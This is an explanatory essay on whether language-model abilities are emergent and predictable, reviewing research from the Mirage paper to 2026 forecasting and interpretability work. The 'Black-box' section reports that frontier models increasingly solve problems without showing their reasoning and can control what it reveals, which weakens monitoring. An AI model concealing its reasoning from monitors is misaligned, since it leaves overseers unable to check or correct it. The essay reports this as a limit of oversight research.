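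Wei mainly objected that the smooth metric measures the wrong thing. Anyone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit seems arbitrary and doesn't help the person asking. According to Rogers and Luccioni, Anderljung and colleagues similarly replied that the metrics that jump are the ones people care about in real tasks. Their paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), is about how governments should regulate the most capable models. It calls the broader difficulty "the unexpected capabilities problem" and warns in a heading that dangerous capabilities can arise "unpredictably and undetected".

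Brando Miranda, one of the Mirage paper's authors, argued the other side of the arithmetic example in his interview with AIhub. He said that a high-school student who forgets to carry a one still gets credit, and nobody concludes from one mistake that the student can't do mathematics. He and Wei are answering different questions. Partial credit is a good way to find out whether a model is learning to add, but it doesn't tell us much about whether to trust the model's sums. A forecaster needs to know both, and needs a reliable way to get from the first to the second.

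Wei said finding such a link would be "very significant". With one, a researcher would take the loss and accuracy of several small models, predict the loss of a large one, and convert it into an exact-match score. In 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that this worked. He and his colleagues had reported an early improvement in the loss, but they could not tell from it when the score would rise. CSET notes a related weakness in the Mirage paper, which is that researchers devised its smooth metrics only after they had seen the jumps. It is much easier to find a measurement that was rising all along once a jump has happened.

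Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepted the Mirage paper's explanation but rejected the conclusion that all emergent abilities are a mirage. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, December 2023), he imagined an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height she can reach grows steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Barak and his colleagues had seen something similar in a network learning a simple mathematical task. Its error dropped abruptly while the relevant weights grew more gradually.

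For many real tasks, nobody knows how capable a model must be to succeed. Reasoning usually takes a series of steps, and one wrong step can ruin everything after it. If a task has 20 independent steps, a model that gets each right 90% of the time finishes it correctly about 12% of the time, and one that gets each right 99% of the time succeeds about 82% of the time. A forecaster who knows that there are 20 steps and can test each one can work this out, but Barak argues that people often can't break a task into predictable pieces before someone has solved it. So even a laboratory that can predict its next model's loss precisely may not know which tasks that model will solve that one trained with a tenth of the computation can't.

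CSET offers a case where this would matter. RAND researchers had groups of people, some with a language model and some without, spend hundreds of hours on plans for biological weapons, and then had the plans scored. The models did not seem to help. But it is hard to say which smooth measurement on a small model would have predicted that result, or would predict the first model that does help. The study also came out almost a year after GPT-4's release, so until then people lacked even an after-the-fact answer about a model they were already using.

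Wei had contrasted abilities that researchers can predict from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, as OpenAI did for some of GPT-4's results, with others that they cannot predict even from models trained with half. Rogers and Luccioni thought this comparison unfair because OpenAI had chosen in advance which test to forecast and had worked to make its training predictable, whereas nobody had prepared to forecast the BIG-Bench results. They are right that this makes unpredictability look less like a fixed property of language models and more like a lack of preparation. It also means that the good forecasts covered only the abilities somebody had chosen to forecast.

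Human forecasters also had a mixed record. CSET reports that in competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, forecasters in 2021 dramatically underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks a year later. Their 2022 forecasts for the following year were much more accurate.

### What FLI said afterwards

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not appear to have published a direct reply to the Mirage paper, and no signatory is known to have replied. FLI's statement at the six-month mark, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), includes comments from eight prominent signatories and does not mention the paper. Among them, the political scientist Danielle Allen still spoke of keeping "human mastery over emergent capabilities to come", and the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that no major company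 had committed to openness about its training data or revealed enough about how its models were built.

Around the same time, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Semafor in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that progress had gone much faster than many had expected. Three years earlier, he said, most experts had thought that AI with GPT-4's command of language and common knowledge was decades away. His complaint was about forecasts of when AI would reach that level. A smooth curve of score against model size would not have corrected those forecasts unless the experts had also known how fast companies would build larger models.

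The fullest restatement came on the letter's first anniversary, when FLI's executive director wrote in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the people who build these systems "do not know what capabilities, or risks, the next generation of AI will have", only that they will be greater, perhaps much greater. He also questioned the need for "vastly more complex, powerful, opaque, and uncontrollable systems". This list resembles the original phrase, but it uses "opaque" instead of "black-box" and omits "emergent". Aguirre gave no reason for the change, and he may not have had the Mirage paper in mind.

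## What later evidence says about each word of the phrase

### Emergent

Aguirre left out "emergent", the word the Mirage paper had put in doubt, and researchers kept testing the idea. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, directly challenged the Mirage paper in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted test scores against pre-training loss instead of model size, because a small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a large one trained briefly. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests.

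Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU (a large set of exam questions in English with four options each), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On these, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores climbed gradually rather than jumping.

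To check whether the metric caused the bend, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the bend remained. The Brier score did improve before the bend, as one would expect from the Mirage paper, but Du and colleagues argue that this wasn't progress on the task. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors over all four options. A model that always gives option A 100% scores 1.5 on average, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is much better, though neither model's probabilities depend on the question. They suspect the same thing happened with the LaMDA results in the Mirage paper, where they estimate that only the largest model beat an even spread of probabilities. That estimate rests on a guess about how the Mirage paper scaled its scores. Du and colleagues did not try continuous metrics on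 the maths problems, so the metric could still explain the bend there.

The Berkeley paper *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also used a continuous, probability-based metric and still found that abilities emerged on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

A Harvard group then proposed an explanation that fits neither side of the dispute. Researchers usually train one model of each size, but in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds, identical except for the random seed, a number that sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. These small models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

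As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but somebody who trained only one model of each size would often have seen a jump. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 40% and 80% at three successive sizes. If one model is trained at each size, the first two will fail and the third will succeed about 43% of the time, which will look like a clear case of emergence. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. They also found one abrupt change in the odds of success. Networks with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

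Their test on real language models is less convincing. Training 80 such models from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two small Qwen models 80 times, retraining them each time on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more. Guessing scores 25%, so the first group was failing to give valid answers. Zhao and colleagues think that learning the multiple-choice format generally causes the jumps on MMLU. If so, part of what Du's and Snell's groups saw on MMLU may be models learning that format.

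The newest experiment, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examines when an ability appears during training. It uses the Pythia models, which have saved copies from many points in training and from ten random seeds per size. In one task, the model sees a sequence of numbers, then the start of the same sequence again, and must continue it. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing of the jump varied a lot between seeds. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some runs of smaller models never did.

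Exact matching can't explain these jumps, because they appear in the probability of a single token, which the Mirage paper's formula assumes will rise smoothly. But the formula describes averages across model sizes, while Baherwani and colleagues followed single prompts through single training runs. A smooth average can consist of many small jumps at different times. Their models also had at most 410 million parameters, so it is unclear how much the findings apply to frontier systems.

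Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) weighed the evidence for and against sharp jumps in a survey also titled *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, which they have since revised. The evidence against is a study by Sun and Wang, which found no sharp transition in 1,186 models on six benchmarks or in 4,569 models on six harder ones. But Sun and Wang pooled models with different designs and training data, so the pooled curve would be smooth even if each family jumped at a different size. The evidence for is an experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text. A model memorised almost nothing from the biographies when their share of the text was below a critical level, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. There was a similar threshold in model size, and both thresholds appeared in the loss, which is a continuous measure.

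Berti and colleagues also object to the Mirage paper's survey of BIG-Bench, which counted a result as possibly emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, and a cutoff that excludes such a series will find few jumps under any metric. Berti and colleagues hold that smoother metrics remove some jumps and leave others. They would rather settle the matter by looking for an internal mechanism behind each ability, but most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not yet been tested this way. Checking the metric has still become standard practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (July 2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, makes it the first step in assessing any claim of emergence.

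### Unpredictable

Researchers have tried to predict a model's loss, its score on an existing test, and the appearance of abilities that nobody has yet measured. They predict loss best, though even that takes more care than is often assumed. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they found no visible law. With 64 combinations, the law appeared but was imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, and extrapolation compounds small errors.

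Test scores are harder to predict, and Schaeffer helped explain why. In 2023 he had told Stanford HAI that people should be able to see AGI coming. A year later he was the first author of *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, written with a larger group that included both his co-authors from the Mirage paper. The paper examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced how the model's raw probabilities on each question became a final score.

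The first quantity in the chain, the log-probability of the correct answer, tracks training computation closely. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between the two was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Comparing the correct answer only with the other listed options lowered that share to about 40%, and scoring the result as right or wrong lowered it further. The share falls because the score also depends on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 40%. If it spreads the rest evenly, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 60% on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting how probability moves among the wrong options, and these movements do not cancel out over a large test.

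Schaeffer and his colleagues found a quantity that improves smoothly, but they could not use it to predict which questions a larger model would answer correctly. They suggested modelling each wrong option separately for each question, and left open whether anyone could do that accurately enough. The failure to predict individual answers does not contradict the Mirage paper, which blamed metrics for the appearance of jumps, but it does undercut the arguments others based on that paper.

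Two later studies disagree sharply about how often benchmark forecasts work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, went up and down, was too noisy to read, showed no trend, or improved suddenly. The pattern also depended on the experimental set-up, and CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but an irregular one in another's. The study used a strict definition of "predictable", which required a nearly straight line after a simple transformation, so the 39% excludes smooth S-shaped curves.

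The more optimistic study comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy *Q* directly from training computation *C*:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

*A* and *α* are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The formula is the same as the Mirage paper's formula for the chance of getting one token right, except that it uses computation instead of size. The Apple group fitted it to smaller runs and then forecast the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation, none of which had been used in the fit. Over 12 benchmarks, the forecasts were off by about 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, the worst case. But the training data and the general design stayed the same. The fit also left out every run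 that scored less than five points above chance, because those scores were too noisy, so the method cannot forecast an ability that has not yet begun to show.

Some evidence suggests that regular curves also describe the leading commercial models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that a simple S-shaped curve fits the upper limit of their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, about as well as a more flexible curve does. The paper fitted the curve to models that already existed.

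Snell and colleagues took on the case that the Apple method leaves out, in which every available model is still guessing. They noticed that fine-tuning, extra training on examples of the task itself, makes an ability show up in weaker models, and that more examples make it show up in weaker models still. They described a test score as flat up to a bend and rising in a straight line after it:

$$\text{score} = B + A\,\max(E - L,\ 0).$$

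*L* is the model's pre-training loss, *B* is the score from guessing, *A* is the steepness of the rise, and *E* is the loss at which the rise begins. They then fitted a curve for how *E* moves with the number of fine-tuning examples *D*:

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where *k*, *α* and *C* are constants unrelated to those in the Apple formula. To forecast when a model will do the task without fine-tuning, they followed this curve back to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

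Snell and colleagues fitted the curve only to copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during its training, nearly all of which scored at or near chance without fine-tuning, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests. They made it with 4.3 times less training computation than the ability needed on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. The tolerance of 0.1 is fairly generous, because a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in model size. On APPS, a hard programming test that Meta's Llama 2 models almost completely failed, they predicted that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. By their conversion, that meant a model with about 325 billion parameters,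 and they had no model of that size to test the prediction on.

Snell and colleagues acknowledge that a factor of four in computation falls far short of the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI achieved for GPT-4 on programming problems, where smaller models were already having some success. A model trained with ten times the computation of its predecessor would be outside the method's tested range. The method also requires a named task and training examples for it, and Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for agents that must combine many skills.

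No one can tell from this evidence which new abilities to look for. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss end up with the same capabilities, but add in a footnote that "we often can not predict these capabilities in advance". The finding also has limits. Berti and colleagues describe work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had matching loss but very different abilities after a change in the kind of text.

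An existing test doesn't guarantee much warning either. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of it and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Models went from failure to considerable success in about eight months, though comparing these scores doesn't test whether abilities emerge with scale, because the models were built with different methods.

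### Black-box

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, calls the making of these models "creation without understanding", but concedes that this exaggerates, since engineers build the networks deliberately and know the arithmetic that each artificial neuron performs. By late 2026 researchers could interpret considerably more of a model's internals than in 2023. In October Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that individual neurons are mostly understandable. He estimated that roughly 90% of those in one open language model have one main function if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's researchers reported in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 components from a model that had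 just learned a task into the previous saved copy of that model, most of the missing ability appeared. Still, knowing what each neuron does doesn't explain why a model chose a particular action, and to understand that, developers rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that this reasoning is becoming less dependable, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing it and can better control what it reveals when asked to. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace it. "Black-box" is therefore less accurate than it was when FLI used it, but nobody yet understands the internals of a frontier model well enough to drop the term.

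### Ever-larger

FLI assumed that laboratories would get more powerful systems by building bigger ones. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had instead been the main source of capability growth in recent years. He wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Public estimates of those operation counts had typically been too high. Kaplan still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures cover only one company and count training operations, not parameters.

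If Kaplan is right, "ever-larger" describes the race less well than it seemed to in 2023, and training computation, which FLI's FAQ used as a proxy for a model's power, becomes a worse proxy each time methods improve. His account also challenges the expectation that new abilities can be predicted. Snell's group and Apple's both forecast the abilities of larger models built in much the same way as the smaller ones. When most of the improvement comes from changes in method, a curve fitted to last year's models may not apply to the next one.
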